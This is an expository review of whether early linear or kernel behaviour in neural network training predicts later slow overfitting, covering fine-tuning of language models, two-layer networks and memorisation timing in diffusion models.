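The linearised model had a test error of 0.319. An eigenvalue separated from the rest only when the step size exceeded a threshold. With large steps, its eigenvector lined up with the training labels, a sign that the network had learned something about the target.

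Wang and colleagues also prove that small steps keep early training close to linear in this setting. If the width, sample size and input dimension grow together and the step size stays fixed, the change in the kernel after any fixed number of steps tends to zero. The smallness of the steps matters here, because Wang and colleagues cite a proof that one sufficiently large step can take a network out of the kernel regime. (Steps above the initial stability limit can do this too, as in the two-weight network.)

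An unchanged distribution of kernel eigenvalues is weaker evidence of linear training than an unchanged kernel, because the eigenvectors can rotate while the eigenvalues stay the same. In both runs in the table with unchanged eigenvalues, the network predicted worse than the linearised model, so it had not reproduced that model's solution.

The same differences appeared in a small convolutional network that Wang and colleagues trained on two classes of CIFAR images. Full-batch gradient descent left the eigenvalue distribution almost unchanged and reached 79% test accuracy. Training with random batches reached 84% and Adam reached 86.4%, and both changed the distribution. However, training does not always start with large steps. Dey and colleagues increased the step size gradually over as much as the first tenth of training, a common practice for language models. A model trained this way could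 behave linearly briefly, while the steps are still tiny.

### Fine-tuning pretrained language models

A linear approximation around the pretrained weights is more likely to work for fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a new task. Good results would show that small changes to an already learned kernel are enough, but not that pretraining itself began linearly.

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a model that predicts missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. In most experiments, they added a prompt that turned the task into filling in a word. For a film review, the model might have to complete "It was ..." with "great" or "terrible".

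The researchers set three criteria: a model using the fixed kernel had to reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance, the linearised network had to achieve at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries had to stay below 2. The fixed kernel consistently met the first criterion on 12 tasks, and all three were met on 8 tasks. These hand-chosen thresholds are generous, since a linearised network can miss almost half of the improvement and still pass.

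The gap between the kernel model and fine-tuning varied widely between tasks. With 16 examples per class, the kernel model scored 88.3% on a sentiment task, where fine-tuning scored 89.0%. On a question-classification task, the kernel model scored 56.0% and fine-tuning scored 80.3%. The prompt there was just a colon, which gave the model very little information about the task.

Malladi and colleagues prove that if a suitable prompt lets an infinitely wide pretrained model solve the task already, fine-tuning needs only a small change and the network behaves linearly. In their experiments, on tasks where the gap between the kernel model and fine-tuning had been only 3 percentage points, removing the prompt widened it to as much as 16.

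The appropriate kernel depends on the optimiser. Early in training, Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient component, so Malladi and colleagues derived a different kernel for it. They also cite a result that a kernel cannot always describe Adam, for example late in training with large batches. Even a good linear description of early fine-tuning might therefore not hold by the time overfitting would begin.

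Recent methods for adapting pretrained models often assume linearity. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that the linear approximation holds for language models, and *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) assumes that it largely holds in fine-tuning even though it often fails in ordinary training. One reason to expect linearity in fine-tuning is that, in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023), the kernel of a pretrained network changed much less from step to step than that of a randomly initialised one.

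Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to enforce linearity instead of assuming it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to some of them, and added a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights. They proved that, for squared loss, a strong enough penalty limits how fast the model can move away from its linearisation. The theorem does not cover their experiments, which used cross-entropy and a variant of Adam.

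| Task | Penalty | Distance from pretrained weights | Difference from linearised outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| Judging grammar | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| Judging sentiment | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| Judging sentiment | 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| Judging sentiment | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |

On the sentiment task, a penalty of 10 reduced weight movement by 87% but reduced the difference from the linearised model by only 17%. A weak penalty made the difference larger. Staying close to the pretrained weights therefore does not reliably indicate linear behaviour, and the paper's title is stronger than these results support. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues themselves say that fine-tuning is not necessarily in the linear regime.

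A fine-tuning experiment also gives direct evidence of feature learning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, to judge the sentiment of tweets, and tracked the Gram matrix of its last hidden layer. Within a few epochs, the largest eigenvalue fell and then rose again, while its eigenvector aligned more closely with the training labels. In a linearised model, the features and their Gram matrix would have stayed fixed.

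## Does following a linear model early imply its slow deterioration later?

At the end of their paper on slow deterioration, Ma and colleagues guessed that a "similar 'resonance' phenomenon also exists" in trained two-layer networks, but left this to future work. By resonance they mean the very large errors of random-feature models near m = n. Early agreement between the network and the random-feature model cannot confirm the guess, because overfitting comes long after the early phase. The outcome depends on what the network does in between. It may stay linear until it has fitted the data, leave the linear regime before overfitting starts, or leave it and later become approximately linear around different weights.

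### If the network stays linear to the end

If a network follows its linear model throughout training, its test error stays close to the model's throughout. If their predictions never differ by more than δ on any input, their root-mean-square test errors never differ by more than δ either. The width theorem of E and colleagues guarantees this kind of agreement, so for the networks it covers, slow deterioration in the linear model does imply slow deterioration in the network.

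But the linear models that those networks follow deteriorate little. The theorem requires a width of at least order n², and Ma and colleagues saw no appreciable overfitting in the random-feature model at m = n². Better constants would not remove the mismatch, because the proof requires the smallest eigenvalue of the network's kernel to stay close to its infinite-width value, whereas severe deterioration requires a finite Gram matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is very close to zero.

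The width condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a network with 2,000 neurons and 200 examples stayed close to its random-feature model throughout. But that network had ten neurons per example, and random-feature models overfit only mildly once m is well above n. The network with 150 neurons, much closer to m = n, moved away from its random-feature model. Neither network followed its random-feature model through a large, late rise in test error.

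### The peak at m = n

The best evidence for the guess comes from final test errors. Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *The Quenching-Activation Behavior of the Gradient Descent Dynamics*, trained two-layer networks of many widths m on 100 examples in ten dimensions, stopping each run when the training error fell below 0.00001. For both target functions, the test error peaked near m = 100, where the random-feature model also does worst. It did not peak near m = 9, where the network first has as many parameters as examples, although it rose steeply between those two widths. The size of the weights, measured by summing |aⱼ|‖bⱼ‖₁ over all neurons, also peaked near m = 100.

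Ma and colleagues attribute the peak to the early phase, when the network stays close to a random-feature model that performs very badly at m = n. This explanation is incomplete because the peak develops last in the random-feature model. A network that followed the model only through the early phase would stop following it before the peak appeared. So either networks near m = n follow the model for much longer, or something else makes them predict badly at that width. The final errors also don't show how long the deterioration took.

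The peak also depends on which weights train. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, calculated the final test error when m, n and d grow in proportion, for Gaussian inputs and a linear target with noisy labels. The error peaks at m = n when only the output weights train, as expected for random features. When only the hidden weights train, the width does not affect the final error, so the peak at m = n disappears.

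The proof of the second result covers smooth activation functions and two scales of starting weights. With large starting weights, the hidden weights barely move relative to their size, and the network follows its tangent kernel. This network is linear throughout, yet it has no peak, because it has md adjustable weights, far more than n, and the nonlinearity of the activation keeps the kernel matrix safely invertible.

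With very small starting weights, the network learns a linear function of its inputs, so its error peaks at d = n instead. At d = 0.9n, fitting the noise adds nine times the noise variance to the test error, whatever the width. Fitting the noise with random features adds the same amount at m = 0.9n.

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they start from different linear models. In the networks with a peak at m = n, the output weights started at or near zero, so at first only those weights could change the predictions. This gave the linear model 100 usable parameters for 100 examples. Ba and colleagues fixed the output weights at ±1/√m, so all the hidden weights could change the predictions from the start. With the same m and d, there would be 1,000 hidden weights.

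In simulations where another ReLU network generated the targets, Ba and colleagues again saw the peak only when they trained the output weights. But they did not train both layers together, and they caution that other starting scales could behave differently. They also note that a peak could occur at widths much smaller than n, which their calculation does not cover.

### If the network leaves the linear regime first

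When a network leaves the linear regime before overfitting begins, we can no longer use the small eigenvalues of its initial kernel to predict when, or whether, it will overfit. This seems to be usual at moderate widths. In the runs with unlimited data, the network left the random-feature model's path when that model's error levelled off. With limited data, the long period of low test error begins at roughly this point. In the synthetic example with 500 features, a network that left the path there would still have 100,000 times its training time so far in which to change its kernel.

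Even a moderate change to the kernel could matter. Suppose a direction starts with an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁸ and a residual of 0.01. With a fixed kernel and features no larger than 1, it can shift predictions by up to 100 over a time of about 10⁸. If feature learning raises the eigenvalue to 10⁻⁴ before the direction has started to fit, and the kernel then stays fixed, the largest possible shift is 1 and the time is about 10⁴, so the harm would come much sooner but be much smaller. Feature learning could also shrink the residual, or lower an eigenvalue that was safe before.

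### If training becomes linear again

Training can also become approximately linear around weights the network has already learned, as often seems to happen in deep networks after the first few epochs. The errors then obey the same equation as before, but with the kernel at the new weights. Slow deterioration is possible again if this kernel has very small eigenvalues, the remaining error has a component along the corresponding eigenvectors, and fitting that component harms predictions on new data. The initial kernel does not determine whether these conditions hold at the new weights.

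For a two-layer network without a scale factor, the kernel at any moment is

K(x, x′) = Σⱼ φ(bⱼ·x) φ(bⱼ·x′) + (x·x′) Σⱼ aⱼ² φ′(bⱼ·x) φ′(bⱼ·x′).

The formula shows how some small eigenvalues could remain after feature learning. The quenched neurons contribute little to the second sum because their output weights are small, but their random features remain in the first because their hidden vectors are nearly fixed. Each active neuron adds a matrix of rank at most d to the second sum. With two active neurons, ten input dimensions and 100 examples, the second sum affects at most about 20 of the 100 directions. In the other directions, the kernel still comes mostly from random features.

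This could help explain why trained networks still do badly near m = n after leaving the random-feature path, but it is uncertain because the split into active and quenched neurons was unclear near that width. If many neurons have moderate output weights, the second sum can raise even the smallest eigenvalues. The published experiments include no measurements of the late kernel that would distinguish between these possibilities.

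### A network followed to the end of training

Montanari and Urbani went further in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, calculating what a two-layer network does from the first step until it fits its training data perfectly.

Their inputs are lists of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the targets have the form

y = g(u·x) + noise,

where u is a fixed direction and g a nonlinear function. This is single-index data, so called because the noise-free target depends on only one combination of the inputs. The network can learn the nonlinear part of g well only if its hidden vectors turn towards u, so their alignment with u is a direct measure of feature learning.

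The network is f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(bⱼ·x). The hidden vectors bⱼ start in random directions and always have length 1, and the output weights aⱼ all start at the same value a₀. Both layers train by gradient flow on the squared loss, with time rescaled so that one unit equals n/d units of ordinary gradient flow. As the width m grows, Montanari and Urbani keep n/(md) constant, at 0.3 in their main examples, so a wider network also gets more data.

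They use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics. When n and d go to infinity together, a few summary quantities stop depending on the particular random data set. These include the size of the output weights, the alignment of the hidden vectors with u, and the overlap between hidden vectors at two different times. These quantities obey a closed set of equations, which one can solve without simulating the network. The number of equations doesn't grow with the width because the neurons all start in equivalent positions.

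To make the equations manageable, Montanari and Urbani add a Gaussian approximation. The network's error on one training example is a function of all the weights, and this function is random because the example is random. They replace it with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. This changes the distribution of the errors but does not linearise the network. For very large m, they guess how each quantity scales with width, check that the guess satisfies the equations, and compare it with numerical solutions. Their account of the late stages is therefore a heuristic calculation, not a proof.

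The size of the output weights limits overfitting. According to a theorem that Peter Bartlett proved in 1996, a network's capacity to fit random noise is at most proportional to

(average of |aⱼ|) × √(d/n).

With n/(md) constant, √(d/n) shrinks as 1/√m, so fitting the noise requires output weights of at least order √m, however the hidden vectors are arranged. For 10,000 neurons, this means weights of at least order 100.

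The course of training depends on whether the output weights start at that scale (a lazy start) or at ordinary size (a small start):

| Start | Time | What the weights do | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | Order 1/m | Hidden vectors move slightly | Falls | Falls equally |
| Lazy | Order 1 | Hidden vectors turn, but not towards u | Falls further | Stays flat |
| Lazy, below a threshold | Order m | Output weights grow | Falls to zero | Rises |
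| Small | Order 1 | Hidden vectors turn towards u | Falls | Falls equally |
| Small | Between 1 and m | Output weights grow slowly | Falls slowly | Stays roughly flat |
| Small | Order m or later | Output weights reach order √m; alignment with u is lost | Falls to zero | Rises |

### From a lazy start

At times of order 1/m, training is essentially linear in the hidden weights and agrees with tangent-kernel theory. The hidden weight vectors move by only about 1/√m, but the output weights are large enough for this to change the predictions. At this stage, the network learns only the linear function of its inputs that best fits the target.

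At times of order 1, the hidden vectors turn substantially, so the initial linearisation no longer applies. They turn at right angles to u, which lets the network fit individual training examples without learning more of the rule. The test error stays flat because the output weights have not grown. On new inputs, the network's nonlinear part still acts as random variation of the same typical size as before.

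The later behavior depends on whether γ = a₀/√m is above a threshold. If it is, the network fits all its training data, including the noise, at times of order 1, and training ends. If it is below the threshold, the training error plateaus above zero until the output weights have grown enough for γ to reach the threshold. This takes a time of order m, not m², so for a network with 1,000 neurons it takes about a thousand times longer.

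This gives a counterexample to the inference from early to late training. Two wide networks, one starting just above the threshold and the other well below it, both follow a linear model at first. The first network then fits the noise without any rise in test error, while the second network's test error rises late in training. Early linearity therefore cannot determine whether a network deteriorates later.

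If the nonlinear part of the gradients behaves like random numbers, the initial tangent kernel should have two groups of learning rates. The d patterns that are linear in the inputs have rates of order a₀²n/(md), and the others have rates of order a₀²/m. For a lazy start, these rates correspond to times of order 1/m and 1, which agrees with the first two stages. But with only 0.3 examples per hidden weight, the linearised network would fit everything in a time of order 1, while the real network takes a time of order m below the threshold. The linear model therefore predicts a perfect fit far too early.

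### From a small start

With output weights of ordinary size, feature learning comes first. At times of order 1, the hidden vectors turn towards u while the training and test errors fall together. If the activation function matches g, the test error approaches the noise level, the lowest any model can achieve.

The output weights then keep growing slowly, by an amount roughly proportional to t/m. This growth has little effect until t is comparable to m. After that, the weights grow to order √m, and the network begins to fit the noise. At the same time, the alignment between the hidden vectors and u shrinks to order 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning." The network keeps the linear part of the rule, because many large output weights can combine the small remaining alignments, but it loses the ability to use u for the nonlinear part.

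The growth of the output weights determines how fast training proceeds. Montanari and Urbani found that the other quantities adjust quickly to the current value of a/√m, almost as they would if it were constant, which physicists call an adiabatic process. Montanari (2025) labels the late stage "neural tangent kernel learning" in the lecture slides *Dynamical phenomena in nonlinear learning*. A network that learns features early in training can therefore end up performing like a kernel method, which does not learn features.

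Suppose one of the paper's examples, with noise of standard deviation 0.3, has 0.262 training examples per hidden weight, a ratio for which Montanari gives the threshold. Test error here means half the mean squared error, so noise alone contributes 0.045. According to the formulas for the test error, a network with a lazy start at half the threshold levels off at about 0.31 and later rises to about 0.34. With a small start, the test error first falls to about 0.045 and then also ends near 0.34. Training too long therefore increases the test error much more after the small start, because that network had learned much more.

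### Simulations and proofs

Montanari and Urbani compared their equations with real two-layer networks trained on small random batches. The inputs had d = 200 dimensions, and each network with m neurons was trained on 0.3md examples, or about 1,900 to 31,000 for the widths in Montanari's slides (32 to 512 neurons). The equations predicted the output weights and both errors well, even though the real networks were not Gaussian and took finite, noisy steps. When the labels were pure noise, the curves for different widths nearly coincided once time was divided by m.

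The agreement supports the overall sequence more strongly than the exact timing. For single-index data and a small initialization, the numerical solutions were not precise enough to show how the length of the final rise scales with width. The evidence is also limited to one kind of data and to two-layer networks.

Part of the result has a rigorous proof that does not use the Gaussian approximation. For a small start, the errors are bounded at first, which limits how fast an output weight can grow. With high probability, no output weight exceeds a₀ + a₁t, where a₁ does not depend on the width. A version of Bartlett's bound then shows that, for bounded activation functions, the test error exceeds the training error by at most

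C(a₀ + a₁t)²/√m,

for a constant C. The gap therefore remains small as long as t is much smaller than m^(1/4).

This guarantee is much weaker than what the mean-field calculation predicts. With 10,000 neurons, and ignoring constants, the guarantee lasts until about t = 10, while the calculation puts overfitting at about t = 10,000. The guarantee also limits only how early overfitting can begin, and does not prove that the network later overfits or loses its features. A second theorem shows that the network follows the equations for early feature learning, but only up to a time that grows more slowly than log m.

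Montanari later restated the bound with √(d/n) in place of 1/√m and with time multiplied by n/(md). In this form, the guarantee depends on the number of examples per input dimension, not on width as such. Montanari and Urbani claim that larger networks overfit later, but they hold n/(md) constant, so their larger networks also have more data. Their result therefore does not show that widening a network delays overfitting on a fixed data set.

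*Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) builds on this work by studying two-layer networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. It separates the fast variables from the slow ones and aims for a more rigorous account of the time scale on which features disappear.

### A similar delay with a different cause

In both the random-feature model and this network, test error can stay low for a long time because fitting the remaining errors requires large weights, which gradient flow builds slowly. In the random-feature model, the eigenvalues of a fixed matrix determine how large those weights must be and how long they take to grow. In the network, the limiting factor is the overall size of the output weights, and the kernel changes as they grow.

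The near-zero eigenvalues at m = n cannot explain the network's delay. The simulations with 200 input dimensions had 60 examples per neuron. A random-feature model with the same neurons would be far below its interpolation threshold and could not fit the noise. By the Marchenko–Pastur formula, its smallest eigenvalue would be about 0.76, compared with 0.0026 at m = 0.9n. The network can fit the noise only because training also changes its hidden vectors.

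A different set of small eigenvalues does match the delay from a small start. With output weights of order 1, the slower group of tangent-kernel rates is of order 1/m, which corresponds to a time of order m. But these rates are proportional to the square of the output weights, so they grow by a factor of order m by the time the network fits the noise. A calculation with the initial kernel gets the order of magnitude of this delay right but leaves out the growth that makes the fit possible. From a lazy start below the threshold, the same calculation gives the wrong time scale.

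Freezing one layer separates the causes more clearly. With the hidden vectors frozen, the network becomes a random-feature model, which still overfits slowly near m = n. In Montanari and Urbani's numerical solutions, freezing the output weights below the threshold prevents the late stage, and the training error stays above zero even though the hidden vectors can still move. The late overfitting therefore depends on the growth of the output weights as well as on the slow convergence of directions present from the start.

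The relation between the final error and the time needed to reach it is also different. Among random-feature models trained on the same data, those with the largest final errors take longest to reach them. In Montanari and Urbani's calculation, the final error approaches a fixed value as the width grows, while the time needed to reach it keeps increasing. The comparison is not exact, because the amount of data increases with the width. The square-root limit on the growth of test error is less useful here because its constant comes from a fixed kernel, but the kernel here grows during training.

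In a random-feature model, removing the weights learned late in training along directions with small eigenvalues should restore the earlier predictions, because the useful features never changed. Montanari and Urbani did not run this test. After feature unlearning, though, the hidden vectors have lost most of their alignment with u, so removing part of the output weights would not restore the nonlinear rule the network had learned.

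## Do diffusion models memorise late for the same reason?

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. They offer a better test of the slow-overfitting argument than two-layer networks, because researchers have measured late overfitting in deep diffusion models and solved a random-feature model of the same task. In both cases, the model first learns to produce new images and only much later starts to copy its training images. Small eigenvalues explain a good part of this delay, but they arise differently from those in the supervised model near m = n.

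### Why a perfect fit copies the training images

To make a training example for a diffusion model, one takes an image x, shrinks its pixel values and adds Gaussian noise ξ:

z = √(1 − σ²) x + σξ.

The noise level σ runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the noisy image z and learns to predict the noise ξ under squared loss. Dividing the best prediction by −σ gives the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images. The score points towards more probable noisy images. Generation starts from pure noise and follows the score in small steps while lowering σ to zero.

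Predicting the noise is equivalent to guessing the clean image. If z can only have come from one of the n training images, the best guess is a weighted average of them, in which image xᵢ has a weight proportional to

exp(−‖z − √(1 − σ²) xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)).

The score that follows from this guess is called the empirical score. At low noise, one image dominates the average. If σ² = 0.02 and the squared distances from z to two shrunken training images are 10 and 11, the nearer one gets about 72 billion times the weight of the other. The last steps of generation therefore lead to a single training image. A model that minimised the training loss exactly would produce almost only copies of training images, unless n were exponentially large in the dimension d.

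### The delay in U-Nets

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long real networks take to reach this point. They trained U-Nets, convolutional networks that process an image at several resolutions, on greyscale 32 × 32 pixel faces from the CelebA collection. The training sets had between 128 and 32,768 images. The networks had base widths of 16, 32 and 64 channels, with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters respectively.

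They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better samples. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

At base width 32, the FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images, n. It then stayed flat, and the model produced no copies of training images, until about 300n steps. With 1,024 images, none of the samples were copies after 190,000 steps, but 47% were after 1.62 million. With fewer than about 330 images, 300n is less than 100,000, so the model starts copying before its samples are good.

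Training and test loss at a fixed low noise level followed the same pattern. They fell together and then separated at a time proportional to n. They always separated before the first copies appeared, so the networks overfitted for a while before they reproduced whole images. With 32,768 images, the two losses were still close after 11 million steps.

Repetition alone cannot explain why memorisation takes longer with more data. With batches of 512 images, 300n steps amount to about 154,000 passes over the data for any n, so the network might start copying images once it has seen each one that many times. To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues used all the images at every step, for n from 128 to 512, so that each image appeared exactly once per step. The memorisation time still grew in proportion to n. This range is narrow, but they found the same scaling with full batches of up to 4,096 examples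 in a small residual network trained on eight-dimensional data from two Gaussian clusters.

Doubling the base width of the U-Net halved both the time to learn and the time to memorise, so their ratio depended only on the training set size n, at least over this 16-fold range of parameter counts. A network never memorises if the training set is so large that the network cannot represent the empirical score, but this limit does not explain why other networks take a time proportional to n to start memorising.

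### Larger models and text

In these experiments, Bonnaire and colleagues trained small U-Nets with stochastic gradient descent, whereas developers mostly use Adam. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) found the same proportionality in much larger models. They used Adam to train U-Nets with about half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 colour images from CIFAR-10. By the end of training, the share of copies ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones. With 16,384 images, the FID reached its best value, 5.4, around the time memorisation began, and then got worse.

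The scaling was regular enough to predict when to stop training. A power law fitted to runs with at most 2,048 images predicted the memorisation time for 16,384 images to within 12%. When Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, was fine-tuned on up to 8,192 captioned images, its memorisation time was also proportional to the number of training images.

In another experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two models on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 CelebA faces and generated images from both with the same random noise. The models produced nearly identical faces until memorisation began, after which their outputs diverged, each moving towards its own training set. So the models had learned what the two sets shared before they learned what was specific to each.

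Diffusion also works for text, by hiding characters instead of adding Gaussian noise. Favero and colleagues trained a transformer with 165 million parameters to fill in hidden characters in 64 to 1,024 passages from Wikipedia. Its validation loss fell, then rose sharply as the model began to reproduce passages almost word for word. The time at which this happened was again proportional to n.

### The matching random-feature model

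To explain the delay, Bonnaire and colleagues solved a random-feature model of the same training task. It predicts the whole score at once, so it has d outputs:

s(z) = A φ(Bz/√d)/√m.

The m rows of B are the frozen random vectors, and training changes only A, starting from zero. The training images are n lists of d independent Gaussian numbers. If these numbers have variance 1, the correct score is −z at every noise level, so the model needs only a linear function of its input to generate correctly.

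Gradient flow is linear in A, and the learning rates come from the m × m matrix of average products between pairs of features. The average runs over the training images and all the noise one could add to them. If an eigenvalue of this matrix is λ, the weights in that direction settle at a rate of 2σ²λd/m, with one unit of time equal to d² units of ordinary gradient flow. When m is much larger than n, and n much larger than d, the eigenvalues fall into distinct groups:

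| Number of eigenvalues | Size | Learning time at fixed noise | Effect on the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | Order m/d | Order 1 | Training and test loss both fall |
| n | Order m/n | Order n/d | Training loss falls, test loss rises |
| m − n − d | A constant | Irrelevant | None |

The d large eigenvalues come from the part of the features that varies linearly with the input. Every training image provides information about the same d input directions, so these eigenvalues hardly depend on n. The n small eigenvalues come from the nonlinear part, which behaves like a separate random vector for each image. Each vector's squared length is proportional to m, and averaging over the data set divides its contribution by n. A larger training set therefore slows memorisation but not the learning of the correct score, and the ratio of memorisation time to learning time grows like n/d.

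This matches the main result for U-Nets, but not every detail. In the theory, the number of features m cancels out of both learning times, whereas wider U-Nets learned faster. The difference probably comes from scaling, since the random-feature model divides its output by √m, while the U-Nets used the same learning rate at every width. The theory also assumes structureless Gaussian data and treats each noise level as a separate problem, while a real diffusion model uses one network for all of them.

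### How this differs from the peak at m = n

The smallest eigenvalue in the slow group is

s² + v²(1 − √(m/n))²,

where s and v depend on the activation function and the noise level. The second term contains the Marchenko–Pastur factor, whose near-zero values around m = n cause the severe overfitting of supervised random-feature models.

In the diffusion model, the delay does not depend on this near-singularity and is clearest when m is much larger than n, where the factor is large and the whole slow group lies near v²m/n. These eigenvalues are small only compared with those of order m/d. The proportionality to n breaks down as n approaches m. With 64 features per input dimension and very little noise, the formula implies that doubling n from 4d to 8d multiplies the slowest time by 2.7, and doubling it from 16d to 32d multiplies it by 5.8.

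At m = n, the smallest eigenvalue falls only to s², because averaging over the added noise keeps it above zero. At low noise, s² is proportional to σ², so the gap between the two times grows as the noise level falls. Bonnaire and colleagues leave open whether this is related to the interpolation threshold.

The harm also has a different source. In supervised regression, a perfect fit can still predict well if it does not need huge weights. In a diffusion model, the perfect fit is itself the wrong answer. This also changes the order in which models go wrong. Supervised random-feature models with the largest final errors take the longest to reach them, while diffusion models with the smallest training sets copy the most and start the soonest. (The comparison is imperfect, because the supervised experiments varied the number of features and not the amount of data.)

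### Each image has 1/n of the weight

Favero and colleagues reached the same scaling without random features. At low noise, the noisy versions of each training image form a small cloud around it. The empirical score points inwards throughout the cloud, with a strength of about 1/σ. The model has to learn this inward pull to copy the image.

To estimate how fast a kernel model learns it, take a function g that resembles the pull towards one image and is zero outside its cloud. The relevant learning rate is

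average of g(x)K(x, y)g(y) over pairs of noisy images ÷ average of g(x)².

A single noisy image lies in the right cloud with probability 1/n, and both members of a pair do with probability 1/n², so the quotient is proportional to 1/n. The pull also has opposite signs on opposite sides of the image, so the constant part of the kernel cancels and only its variation across the cloud remains. This multiplies the quotient by σ for the tangent kernel of a ReLU network and by σ² for random features. Learning the pull therefore takes time of order at least n/σ for the tangent kernel and n/σ² for random features.

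Strictly, the quotient is an average of several eigenvalues, so it bounds the slowest learning time, not the time when copies first appear. But the strength of the pull does not depend on n. If copying begins once the network has learned a fixed fraction of that pull, copies should also first appear at a time proportional to n, as the experiments found.

The argument assumes a fixed kernel. To test whether it holds without one, Favero and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 8,192 neurons on Gaussian data in 64 dimensions, using one scaling that makes training lazy and another that lets the network learn features. In both cases, the memorisation time was consistent with n/σ. It stayed the same for batch sizes from 8 to the full 128 examples. With Adam, the time changed by a constant factor but remained proportional to n.

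The scaling appears with and without feature learning, so we can't use it to tell whether a network is in the linear regime. It probably appears in both cases because the factor of 1/n comes from the loss, where each image has a weight of 1/n, and feature learning does not change that.

The same reasoning suggests that a model can memorise some images early even if the average delay is long. An image that appears a hundred times in the training set has a hundred times the weight in the training loss, so a model could memorise it about a hundred times sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduce some of their training images.

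### What repeated noising does to the kernel

Establishing the cause requires the eigenvalues of the U-Net's own kernel, not just a matching time scale. Urfin and colleagues first worked out what these eigenvalues should look like. In their model, each of the n images appears with k different samples of noise, chosen before training. With k = 1, the task is ordinary regression on n noisy examples. As k grows, the task approaches real diffusion training, which uses fresh noise each time an image is shown.

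They calculated the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix for a fixed kernel and large n and d. The large eigenvalues are of order nk/d, and their eigenvectors follow the main directions in which the images vary. When k is above 1, there is also a second group of eigenvalues, of order k, whose eigenvectors involve the differences between noisy versions of the same image. After scaling, the components along these two groups of eigenvectors are learned at rates of order 1 and d/n, so the delay is again proportional to n.

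With k = 1, the second group of eigenvalues is absent. The small eigenvalues behind memorisation therefore come from showing the same image with different noise, which has no counterpart in ordinary supervised regression. The final error also depends on k. When k is above 1 and training runs to the end, the prediction averaged over many possible training sets stays wrong, however many examples there are per dimension. If training stops at the best time instead, this error vanishes as the data set grows.

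Urfin and colleagues computed the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network on CelebA faces. It also had a group of large eigenvalues proportional to n and a group of small ones independent of n. But there were about n large eigenvalues, rather than the d that the theory predicted. The researchers suggest this is because natural images vary much more in some directions than in others.

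### Removing the slow directions

With this fixed kernel, Urfin and colleagues could remove the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, choosing how many to keep, and see whether copying stopped. They used 256 to 3,072 faces with eight noise samples per face.

The images became plausible at roughly the same number of directions for every n, while the number at which copying began grew in proportion to n. For large enough n, the test error was lowest with about n directions. With 3,072 training faces, an intermediate number of directions produced new faces that differed from the training images in hairstyle, accessories and apparent gender. With all 24,576 directions, every displayed sample reproduced a training image. When there were few training images, copying started before the samples looked plausible, as it did in the U-Nets.

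This establishes the mechanism for a fixed convolutional kernel. For a network that learns features, the evidence is good but less direct. Urfin and colleagues trained a U-Net of finite width on 256 faces and recomputed its kernel during training. Before the first step, the eigenvalues already formed two groups, with a gap near the 256th. The eigenvalues rose and fell during training, but the gap remained and became sharper, while the share of copies rose from 0 to 86%.

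They then trained a U-Net with a penalty on large weights, adjusting its strength to match the 256th eigenvalue as the kernel changed. For a fixed kernel, this kind of penalty mainly suppresses directions with smaller eigenvalues. The U-Net produced no copies in 10,000 steps, compared with about 50% without the penalty, and its test loss was no worse.

In a feature-learning network, however, a weight penalty removes the slow directions and also affects which features the network learns. In this run, the group of small eigenvalues gradually lost its distinct shape. Part of the benefit could therefore have come from a different kernel. The eigenvalues also do not show whether the same directions stayed slow throughout. Tracking one training set of 256 images does not test whether the small eigenvalues predict the memorisation time as n changes.

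The U-Net results therefore support a version of the slow-overfitting argument that uses the kernel measured during training. They do not show that the initial kernel could have predicted the timing, because the eigenvalues changed in size, although their division into two groups persisted.

### What a fixed kernel cannot generate

*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) studies lazy training with about as many examples as input dimensions. It uses the exact average over the noise and a kernel that depends only on the inner product of two inputs, as in a wide fully connected network. Training has three phases. The model first learns a useful linear approximation to the score. It then drives the training loss to zero by adding narrow bumps around the training images, while its output elsewhere becomes the score of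 pure noise. Finally, it reaches the empirical score and memorises the data.

Overfitting and copying are thus separate events. In the second phase, the model fits its training data perfectly, but the paths it follows during generation miss the bumps, so it does not reproduce training images. It also loses the correlations between pixels, and its samples get worse. This separation fits the lag that Bonnaire and colleagues saw between the rise in test loss and the first copies, although their U-Nets kept producing good images during the lag.

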